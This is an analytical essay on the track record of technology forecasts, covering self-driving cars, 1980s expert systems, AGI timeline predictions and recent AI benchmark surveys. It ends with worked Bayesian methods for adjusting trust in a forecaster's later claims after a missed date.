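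This record covers only self-driving cars, which have to be safe around pedestrians and need regulators' permission in many places. Software that does office work faces fewer such obstacles. Todd found that most recent forecasts of AI progress underestimated its speed.

The people who made these forecasts also had a financial interest in them. GM's share price had risen sharply before its 2017 presentation as investors bet on its plans for self-driving and electric cars, and Musk's current pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis. The base rate of 5–20% is therefore most useful for judging a company that gives a date for its first product of a new kind. It is much less useful for judging independent forecasters, and no use for judging sceptics.

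## The record of expert system forecasts

Most self-driving car forecasts described the right technology but expected it too soon, while expert system forecasts also got the method wrong. In the early 1980s, forecasters predicted that computers would soon do the work of human experts, and that people would achieve this by writing down what experts know. Computers now do a lot of expert work, but they started decades later and do it by learning from data.

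### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base is a collection of human-written rules. The inference engine is a general program that looks for rules whose conditions hold, adds their conclusions to the stored facts, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, Johnson's 1984 study for the research firm Ovum, gives an example rule for nuclear reactors: if pressure in the main cooling system is falling and the high-pressure injection system is on, then the cooling system is in danger. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts to find such rules.

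Stanford's MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections, became one of the most famous expert systems, but Johnson found few medical systems in routine use by 1984.

The main commercial success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure each customer's order after failing to write an ordinary program for the job. By early 1984 XCON had more than 2,000 rules and had reduced configuration errors from 35% to 2%. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it saved DEC $25 million a year.

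### What forecasters expected

Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group built several of the pioneering expert systems, wrote one of the best-known forecasts with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. In *The Fifth Generation*, a magazine extract from their 1983 book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) argued that "reasoning machines" would transform the economy. They thought Japan would gain a decisive advantage from these machines, "perhaps by the middle of the next decade".

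The book *The Fifth Generation* used as its evidence a ten-year project of the same name, which the Japanese government launched in 1982. The government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to match that amount. It wanted computers for the 1990s that could hold a conversation, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions.

Others forecast the size of the market. IEEE Computer's *Rapid Growth Predicted for AI-Based System* (1983) reported a forecast by International Resource Development that yearly AI revenue would reach $8 billion in ten years. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) predicted slower growth, at 50% a year. The Government of Canada (1985) told businesses that the world market for expert systems could top $1.2 billion within five years.

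Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983) were more cautious in *Expert Systems*, a report for the consultancy Butler Cox. They listed 41 expert systems and judged that only XCON had made a real commercial impact.

### What had happened by the early 1990s

The table's 1993 figures come from the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. The 1989 counts come from Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990).

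| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| International Resource Development, 1983: AI revenue grows from $70 million to $8 billion in ten years | About $900 million worldwide in 1993 |
| INPUT, 1985: spending on expert system applications reaches $455 million by 1990 | $350 million in North America in 1993 |
| Government of Canada, 1985: expert systems could top $1.2 billion worldwide within five years | The whole AI market was smaller than that in 1993 |
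| Johnson, 1984: over 1,000 small systems and barely 200 major ones in the US by 1988 | Several thousand small to mid-sized and several hundred mid-sized to large by the end of 1989 |
| Chang and colleagues, 1983: no revolution in data processing within five years | Correct |

The $8 billion forecast required revenue to grow by 61% a year. Actual growth was at most about 29% a year, and even that is an overestimate because the 1993 figure includes systems that organisations built for their own use.

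Johnson did better by asking how many systems people could build. The United States had only about 700 knowledge engineers in 1984, and a major system typically took three years to build.

Four large companies that sold AI software lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. But the Commerce Department estimated that 70–80% of the 500 largest American companies used AI to some degree. One AI program that scheduled the movement of troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War reportedly saved more money than the Pentagon's research agency had spent on AI in 30 years.

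The Fifth Generation project cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Feigenbaum later helped evaluate it and found that its machines had reached their planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences per second. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Computer makers lost interest, partly because the project relied on Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream. In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, according to a New York Times story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

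Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact so far at close to zero but thought it would probably become enormous in the long run. He gave no date, so an observer can't score the forecast.

### What became of the systems

Sales figures don't show whether expert systems were useful to the companies that built them. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to find out what had happened to an important group of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and companies had abandoned or stopped using most of the rest. If the losses were steady, about one system in five disappeared each year. At that rate, a company with 100 systems would have had to build 20 a year to keep the same number.

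Gill found that the short-lived systems failed mainly because users didn't accept them, developers left, companies had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or priorities changed. Most hadn't failed on technical performance or cost.

This is the best evidence against blaming the method, because better managers might have saved some of these systems. Reluctant users and changing priorities can end any software project, but losing a developer does more damage when the program consists of rules that somebody has to keep revising. Gill followed only systems that had reached the catalogue, so we can learn little from the study about projects that failed earlier. In 1984 Johnson listed more than 180 American and British projects, of which perhaps 20 were in routine use.

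### Why waiting longer would not have helped

Extracting knowledge from experts was slow and expensive. Chang and colleagues estimated that a typical system cost $1 million or more, and expected a large knowledge base to be as hard to maintain as to build. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, thought the programming approach behind the early systems suited small knowledge bases that rarely changed.

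Expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew, because a new rule could change the effect of old ones. A system with 100 rules has about 5,000 pairs of rules, and one with 2,000 has about 2 million. The rules affect each other in only a few of those pairs. XCON's designer, John McDermott, kept the problem manageable by splitting XCON's task into steps with a fixed order, but much expert work is harder to divide up.

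The rules were also brittle, so the system had nothing to fall back on when a case lay outside them. A system that had the whole tax code as rules would still accept a return claiming 300 children unless someone had written a rule against it. The Canadian government warned businesses that if they wanted an expert system to handle a problem, the solution "must never depend on common sense."

Faster computers wouldn't have removed these obstacles. The Fifth Generation project reached its speed target, but useful applications didn't follow. Prolog may explain part of that failure, but American companies moved to mainstream languages and computers in the late 1980s, and their sales still fell far short of the forecasts.

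The forecasters were wrong about where the method was heading. Another year would have given companies more rules to maintain and no cheaper way to maintain them.

### What people could see at the time

McCarthy (1984) was among those who saw the limits early. In *The Fifth Generation*, a review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, he had little doubt that Japan would build its new machines, but he thought common sense required "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He was right about both the machines and the applications.

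At a conference the same year, McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, discussed researchers' fear that expectations were too high and would "eventually result in disaster".

Optimists knew about the obstacles too. Feigenbaum and McCorduck listed the difficulty of putting human knowledge into machines, but expected the Japanese project to remove it. INPUT warned that a shortage of knowledge engineers could stop expert systems altogether, in the same report that forecast growth of 50% a year.

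Other evidence supported the optimists until about 1990. The Butler Cox Foundation (1987), which had published Chang and colleagues' cautious report, now called expert systems "a major step forward". Time magazine reported that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 systems and expected 2,000 by 1990.

In January 1990 Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter announced that the "AI winter", a slump in money and enthusiasm for AI, was over. Its editors counted eight of their predictions for 1989 as right and two as wrong, but admitted that the predictions had been general and conservative. Their numerical forecasts did worse. Sales fell short of them in four of the five software categories the newsletter tracked.

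Nobody in 1988 could know that most of the systems in Gill's study would be out of use by 1992, or how well computers would eventually learn from data, though there were hints. In 1984 Johnson described ExpertEase, a program that worked out rules from examples, and thought later versions might help with the shortage of knowledge engineers. In the mid-1990s the Commerce Department expected neural networks, which also learn from examples, to grow quickly and perhaps overtake expert systems.

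### How much credit the forecasts earn

An observer today might say that Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right in the end. To see how much credit that deserves, suppose that in 1983 an enthusiast for expert systems and a sceptic about hand-written rules had given these chances for the next 50 years:

| Outcome | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Computers do much expert work, mostly with hand-written rules | 80% | 10% |
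| Computers do much expert work, mostly by another method | 10% | 40% |
| Computers do little expert work | 10% | 50% |

Computers came to do this work by a different method from the one the enthusiast expected. The enthusiast had given success by another method a 10% chance and the sceptic had given it 40%, so the result favours the sceptic by 4 to 1. Comparing their forecasts of the outcome alone, 90% and 50%, would favour the enthusiast by 1.8 to 1, but almost all of the enthusiast's confidence came from the method that failed.

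The date also matters. Suppose the enthusiast's forecast was lognormal with a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.5, which gives about a two-thirds chance of arrival within 6 to 16 years. If the observer puts the arrival at about 2023, it took 40 years. Someone with a median of 50 years and a sigma of 0.7 would have given that date about 30 times as much probability as the enthusiast did. The enthusiast would still have given it about 4 times as much probability as someone who gave computers only a 1% chance of doing expert work in the next century, spread evenly over the years.

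The forecasters deserve credit for predicting the outcome, but only relative to people who thought it almost impossible. Their prediction of the method deserves credit only for narrow tasks such as DEC's.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck also deserve some credit for stressing how much knowledge would matter, since today's language models owe much of their ability to the enormous amount of text they learn from. But anyone who acted on the forecast in the 1980s was relying on expert systems to work. A company that bought expensive workstations to run them in 1985 gained nothing from the success of language models almost 40 years later.

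### What an observer in 1988 should have concluded

By 1988 the evidence was mixed. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), in *Expert systems*, described a "terrible period" in which the leading American software companies had all made losses. They also contacted 29 banks at the forefront of the technology and found working systems in 19. Of the 12 they studied more closely, at least seven had started using their systems within the past year.

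Johnson proposed a test in 1984. If major projects, particularly in oil and finance, did not begin to deliver results between 1984 and 1986, hopes for expert systems were unrealistic. In finance the results came about two years late, and users succeeded partly by choosing less ambitious tasks. Their success was therefore weak evidence about whether rules could handle the rest of expert work, although an observer could easily have seen the delay as only a timing error.

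An observer could have compared three hypotheses about hand-written rules. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Hypothesis | Probability in 1983 | Chance of the 1988 evidence | Probability in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules work for most expert work | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Rules work for narrow, stable tasks | 40% | 40% | 76% |
| Rules are hardly any use | 20% | 5% | 5% |

If rules worked for most expert work, there should have been more large successes like XCON by then, and software companies should have been healthier. But leading banks were adding new systems, which they wouldn't have done if rules were hardly any use.

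Johnson and colleagues expected the industry to grow by more than 30% a year well into the 1990s. The Commerce Department found that AI vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, or grew a little over 15% a year. That growth is consistent with a technology that was useful for a limited range of tasks.

The observer also needed a new estimate of when computers would do most expert work. Adding a year or two to the old date made sense only if rules could do the job. Otherwise the date depended on someone finding a better method, and an exponential forecast, which assumes the same chance every year, suits that kind of discovery. A 3% chance each year would have put the median around 2011, with about a one-in-three chance of a wait beyond 2023. Forecasts of general machine intelligence had been failing since the 1950s, which was another reason to expect a long wait.

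## The record of AGI timeline forecasts

Some of the earliest forecasts of machine intelligence were precise enough to score. On 14 November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a speech he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contained four predictions for the next ten years.

The table shows three of them alongside some later claims that Muehlhauser (2016) traced to their sources in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

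| Claim | Forecast date | Position in December 2026 | Slippage factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Arrived in 1997 | 4 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Arrived between 1996 and 2026, depending on the definition | 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | 1967 | Hasn't happened | At least 6.9 |
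| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Pending | At least 3.3 |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines can take on all the hardest problems in science | 1978 | Pending | At least 4 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: people have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI | Within a generation, so about 1997 | Pending | At least 2 |

The remaining prediction was that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer. It has no clear arrival date, because nobody said which critics would decide.

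Chess gives the clearest slippage factor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). That was about 39.5 years after the 1957 speech, which had forecast ten. Computers can't hold the official title, so beating the champion is a fair reading of the forecast.

On chess alone, Simon and Newell made a timing error. But many early researchers cared about chess because they thought a program that played it well would contain the core of human intelligence. That expectation was a direction error, because Deep Blue relied on enormous computing power and could only play chess.

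The date when a computer first proved an important theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. A stricter judge might wait until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so someone who thinks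 the computer has to make the whole discovery might not count this proof.

### Claims that people misremember

Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years is often dated 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, since the same passage says people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if machines were better at every job, people could still do the jobs where the gap is smallest. Simon's forecast of what machines would be able to do was still far too early.

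Minsky has a better defence. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. He denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist also got Alan Turing's first name wrong and said the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Observers judging Minsky should use his 1967 claim instead.

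The British mathematician Good is the most interesting early forecaster because he gave a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that people built one within a century. This is roughly a lognormal forecast with a median of 1979 and most of its probability between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

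The passage of eleven years explains very little of that move. Good had never thought that a machine was likely before 1970, so if his range was one standard deviation either side of the median, ruling out those years moves the median by less than a year. The rest of the move came from what he had learned about how difficult the problem was, or from the later forecast describing a more capable machine.

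Other people at the time were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. In 1977 John McCarthy thought human-level AI would take between five and 500 years.

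### What a larger collection shows

Famous failures are a poor source of base rates because people remember them for failing. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a broader database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled from the literature. Ninety-five of the statements gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took its midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He had to use his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline.

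Gaps of fifty years between experts' forecasts were common. About a third of the forecasts, 34 of the 95, put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, 12 put AI within five years of their expected death.

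They also drew two conclusions that haven't held up well. One was that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from misreading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The column they thought marked experts showed whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so some people, including Rodney Brooks and Good, were in both groups.

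Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much like the full set, and inferred that recent forecasts probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed forecasts are a biased sample, because forecasts with short timelines fail sooner.

Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, ten people predicted AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30. By the end of 2010, with no AI, 60 forecasts have failed, of which 30 are ten-year forecasts, 20 are twenty-year and 10 are thirty-year. Ten-year forecasts are half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts. If people's forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts in the database should also have had shorter timelines than the rest. They didn't, which if anything hints that habits had changed, although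 15 cases are weak evidence.

AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, also compared old and new forecasts, using a version of the database it had cleaned up and cut to 65 entries. Forecasts from before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic, and all put AI less than 30 years away.

AI Impacts treats the tendency of predicted AGI dates to move later as only weak evidence that AI forecasts are worthless, though people often cite it to show this, because some reasonable forecasts also move later as time passes. Under an exponential forecast, for example, the median wait never changes, so the median date moves later for as long as AGI has not arrived.

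How an observer came across a forecast also matters. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. People with a startling date are more likely to announce it. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that median dates from people in the field could be about two decades too early because optimists are more likely to enter it. That was a sensible guess in 2015 but looks much less safe now. If AGI arrives around 2030, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 will have been close, and moving it two decades later would have made it much less accurate.

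### Why nobody can score AGI dates yet

We can score a forecast only once we know its outcome, and every AGI forecast scored so far has been a miss. Simon's date has passed, so his forecast counts as a miss, while a forecast of 2100 can't be scored yet. Until AGI arrives, whoever gave the latest date will always rank best. That ranking could reverse as soon as AGI arrives, as it did for the early forecaster and the sceptic in the tax example.

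In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. They attribute much of the disagreement to different definitions of AGI, but note that people in the same organisation who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) recommends asking forecasters for chances over a range of dates. If someone gives a high chance that an event will happen by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a score based on that one deadline treats them as badly wrong, while a full distribution shows that they were nearly right. But a distribution still can't be tested until an event happens, so for now observers have to rely on forecasts of narrower milestones.

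### How AI researchers changed their minds

Surveys at least show how a large group's expectations change. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the largest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which they questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave most of their respondents a definition that was slightly easier to meet, covering more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

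| Survey | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The date barely moved in six years and then moved 13 years in one. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Before that, some forecasts changed even though the average was stable. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and the forecast from the 49 whose answers they could match had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change could easily have been chance in such a small group, but it gives no sign that these researchers expected the faster progress.

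The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence seems never to have been very firm. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, while their dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. The wording of the question also affected the date more than the year's developments did. People who gave a date for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for fixed dates implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116 instead of 2047.

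An observer should therefore treat 2047 as a rough average of answers to different questions. That figure also doesn't reflect anything researchers have learned since the 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues still described in early 2026 as the most recent large one.

### Forecasts that were too late

The same survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward. The researchers' median forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, and 22 years for theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem, was proved about three years after the survey. OpenAI had already released a solution to another, about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

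The researchers forecast that a Millennium Prize Problem would take 27 years to solve, but it took 3, giving a slippage factor (actual time divided by forecast time) of about 0.11. Simon and Newell's chess forecast erred in the other direction, as the milestone took four times as long as they predicted. If the researchers' forecast had been an exponential distribution with a median of 27 years, it would have given a solution within three years a chance of about 7%.

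Armstrong and Sotala had cited the Riemann hypothesis as hard to forecast, because a solution would take insight as well as effort. They thought its age suggested that a proof probably wasn't close, and the proof came 14 years later. They were right about how uncertain such dates are, and observers should remember that forecasts can be too late as well as too early.

Professional forecasters made similar errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among other things, AI's scores by mid-2025. The questions covered MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. They also covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the institute checked the forecasts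 that year, it found that both groups had given low chances to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, which makes the slippage factors about 0.2 and 0.4.

Multiplied together, the three likelihood ratios favour the experts by about 30 to 1, but all three results depend on how fast AI was improving, so they aren't independent. Counted as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The experts were less wrong, but anyone who relied on their forecasts would still have been badly surprised.

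### The 2025 AI Digest survey

One recent set of forecasts is specific enough to check for both overestimates and underestimates. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast several measures for the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 forecasters were early in their careers, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

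| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
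| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks. They predicted the scores on two almost exactly, overestimated one and underestimated the other two, Cybench by the most. Some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because it tests hacking ability.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because their starting figure was months old. Epoch AI puts the true rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. It actually grew 4.8 times. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem,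 when about 0.6% did.

Some people also gave 80% intervals. On every question except revenue, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the true value. On revenue, 58% did. This is good evidence that they weren't wildly overconfident, but it is weaker than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome.

### Whom to trust when the camps tie

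Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the five benchmarks, with 0.059 compared with −0.014 for the earlier group, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

The benchmarks should barely move an observer's odds between the two camps on AGI, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends both on how quickly benchmark scores will rise and on how well a high score predicts performance on real work, so two people can agree about the scores and be decades apart on AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree largely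 about what benchmarks show.

Five results from one year are too few to show a small difference in skill, so the tie doesn't prove that the camps are equally good. But it does mean that an observer shouldn't trust someone's one-year forecasts more or less based on whether they expect AGI soon. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts also shouldn't make the observer much more confident in that person's AGI date.

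Questions on which the camps disagree would be more useful, such as how much AI speeds up real research or how much customers will pay for AI. The revenue result is some evidence against the view that models were getting higher scores without getting much more useful. It also surprised the sample as a whole, which was more bullish about AI than almost any other group.

A high rank in one such survey doesn't prove much about an individual forecaster either. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 for 2025, then made the forecast about software tasks for 2026 that looked much too conservative within two months. That is only one forecast, but AI progress had sped up, and her 2025 rank was a poor guide to how accurate the forecast would be.

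### The swings of 2025 and 2026

Individual forecasters have also tended to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. In 2023 and 2024, most of the well-known people who gave more than one AGI date moved theirs earlier. During 2025 most moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, also moved later. Benjamin Todd was an exception and moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, all those who revised their dates moved them earlier.

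By December 2026, Lifland and his colleagues had moved their dates earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic.

A smaller swing, in the AI Digest survey, shows how forecasters can overcorrect. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters were right to update, and they ended up closer to the result, but they went slightly too far.

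Forecasters who moved later one year and earlier the next made small changes compared with the uncertainty they had stated, which weakens the objection critics could make that they don't know anything. Kokotajlo's median moved by two or three years during 2025, while his 80% interval early in 2026 was more than 20 years wide. His views have changed far more since 2018, when, according to the AI Futures Project, his median was 2070, later than the estimates in surveys of researchers at the time.

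The agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were reacting to the same models and measurements and they read each other's work. If ten of them move their dates earlier in the same spring, an observer should mostly update on the news they were responding to, and only once. If the observer had already taken that news into account, the ten revised dates add little, unless some of the forecasters have information that the observer doesn't, as staff at AI companies sometimes do.

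## Applying the update to the forecaster's later claims

By the time January 2027 has passed without an AI tax accountant, the forecaster will probably have given new dates, predicted how AI will affect the economy and advised governments on how to prepare. An observer should trust each of these later claims less only to the extent that it depends on the assumption that failed.

### The shared-assumption rule

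Call the later claim C and the assumption behind the missed date A. The observer's belief in C is an average over the two possibilities:

P(C) = P(C if A) × P(A) + P(C if not A) × P(not A)

A miss lowers P(A). If it has no other bearing on C, then

fall in P(C) = fall in P(A) × [P(C if A) − P(C if not A)]

The difference in square brackets is the share of the discount that applies to the claim. It is 1 for a claim that is certainly true if the assumption holds and certainly false if it doesn't, and 0 for a claim that is equally likely whether or not the assumption holds.

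The tax forecaster assumed that AI systems' error rate on tax returns would halve every year. Suppose the observer gave that assumption a 60% chance, and thought the chance of a miss was 30% if it held and 90% if it didn't. After the miss, the assumption has a 33% chance. The forecaster's other claims then change as follows:

| Later claim | Chance if the assumption holds | Chance if it fails | Before the miss | After the miss |
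|---|---|---|---|---|
| New date: AI does all of a bookkeeper's work by 2030 | 80% | 20% | 56% | 40% |
| What is possible: AI can some day do all of a tax accountant's work | 98% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Consequence: firms cut half their staff within two years of the system's arrival | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy advice: a retraining scheme started now will be worth its cost | 90% | 60% | 78% | 70% |

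The new date gets 60% of the discount because the forecaster derived it from the same error rates. The claim about what is possible gets 8% of it. Simon and Newell's date for chess was 30 years too early, but they were right that a computer could beat the world champion.

A missed date usually doesn't count against a forecaster's claims about consequences, unless those consequences depend on speed. If the forecaster said firms would cut staff because the change would come too fast for anyone to adapt, a slower arrival counts against that claim too.

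Policy advice is the hardest to sort because it often combines the other types. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, for example, combined a date with a claim about consequences. An observer has to find out which assumption failed and whether the advice would still be good without it.

A miss can also weaken a later claim by showing that the forecaster has poor judgement. This matters when the observer has only the forecaster's word. Suppose the forecaster says that accountancy firms are already planning layoffs, and nobody else has looked into it. An observer who now trusts the forecaster less should find the claim less believable, even though it has nothing to do with error rates. If the firms have published their plans, the observer can read them, and the missed date is irrelevant.

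### Correcting the next date

When the forecaster gives a new date for a different event, the observer can correct it using the slippage factors from earlier forecasts. Working with the logarithms of these factors is best, because taking twice as long as forecast and taking half as long then count as equal and opposite errors.

Suppose each forecaster has a typical slippage factor, and that the logarithm of this factor follows a bell curve across forecasters with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of forecasters then have a typical factor between 0.6 and 1.65. Individual forecasts vary around the forecaster's typical factor with a standard deviation of 0.6, again in logarithms. After n independent forecasts have come true, early or late, the observer should give their average a weight of

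w = n × 0.5² / (n × 0.5² + 0.6²) = n / (n + 1.44)

and the correction is

correction = exp[(1 − w) × m + w × (average of ln S)]

where S is the slippage factor of each past forecast and m is the logarithm of the factor the observer would expect from a forecaster with no record. This is shrinkage. The starting point m has the same weight as 1.44 forecasts.

The tax forecaster predicted the system would arrive in two years. If it takes three, the slippage factor is 1.5. If we have no reason to expect forecasters in general to be early or late, m is 0. One forecast gets a weight of 41%, so the correction is 1.5 to the power of 0.41, or 1.18, and the forecaster's next prediction of three years becomes about 3.5 years. If five independent events had each taken 1.5 times as long as forecast, the weight would be 78% and the correction 1.37, so the prediction would become about 4.1 years.

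A base rate from past records changes m. The self-driving car forecasts had a median slippage factor of at least 2.4, which is a reasonable starting point for a company announcing its first product of a new kind. Independent forecasters of AI progress have recently tended to be too late, so their starting point might be below 1, and 0.8 is used here as an illustration. The table gives the observer's median when the forecaster says "three years":

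| Starting point | No record | One event that took 1.5 times the forecast span | Five such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 2.4 | 7.2 years | 5.9 years | 5.0 years |

In the last row, the observer trusts the company's dates more after the late arrival, because taking 1.5 times as long as predicted is good by the standards of self-driving cars.

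These numbers apply to systems that arrived late. If the tax system still hasn't arrived after three years, the observer knows only that its slippage factor will be more than 1.5. The correction to the forecaster's other dates is then about 1.44 instead of 1.18.

The calculation also assumes that the error in the next forecast is independent of the last one. If the forecaster uses the same model of progress again, they will repeat most of the old error. Suppose the model accounts for 80% of the variance in the errors of individual forecasts. One event that took 1.5 times as long as forecast should then lengthen the next forecast from that model by a factor of 1.43, so "three years" becomes about 4.3. A forecaster who has already slowed their model of progress because of the miss has made some of this correction, so applying all of it again would count part of the miss twice.

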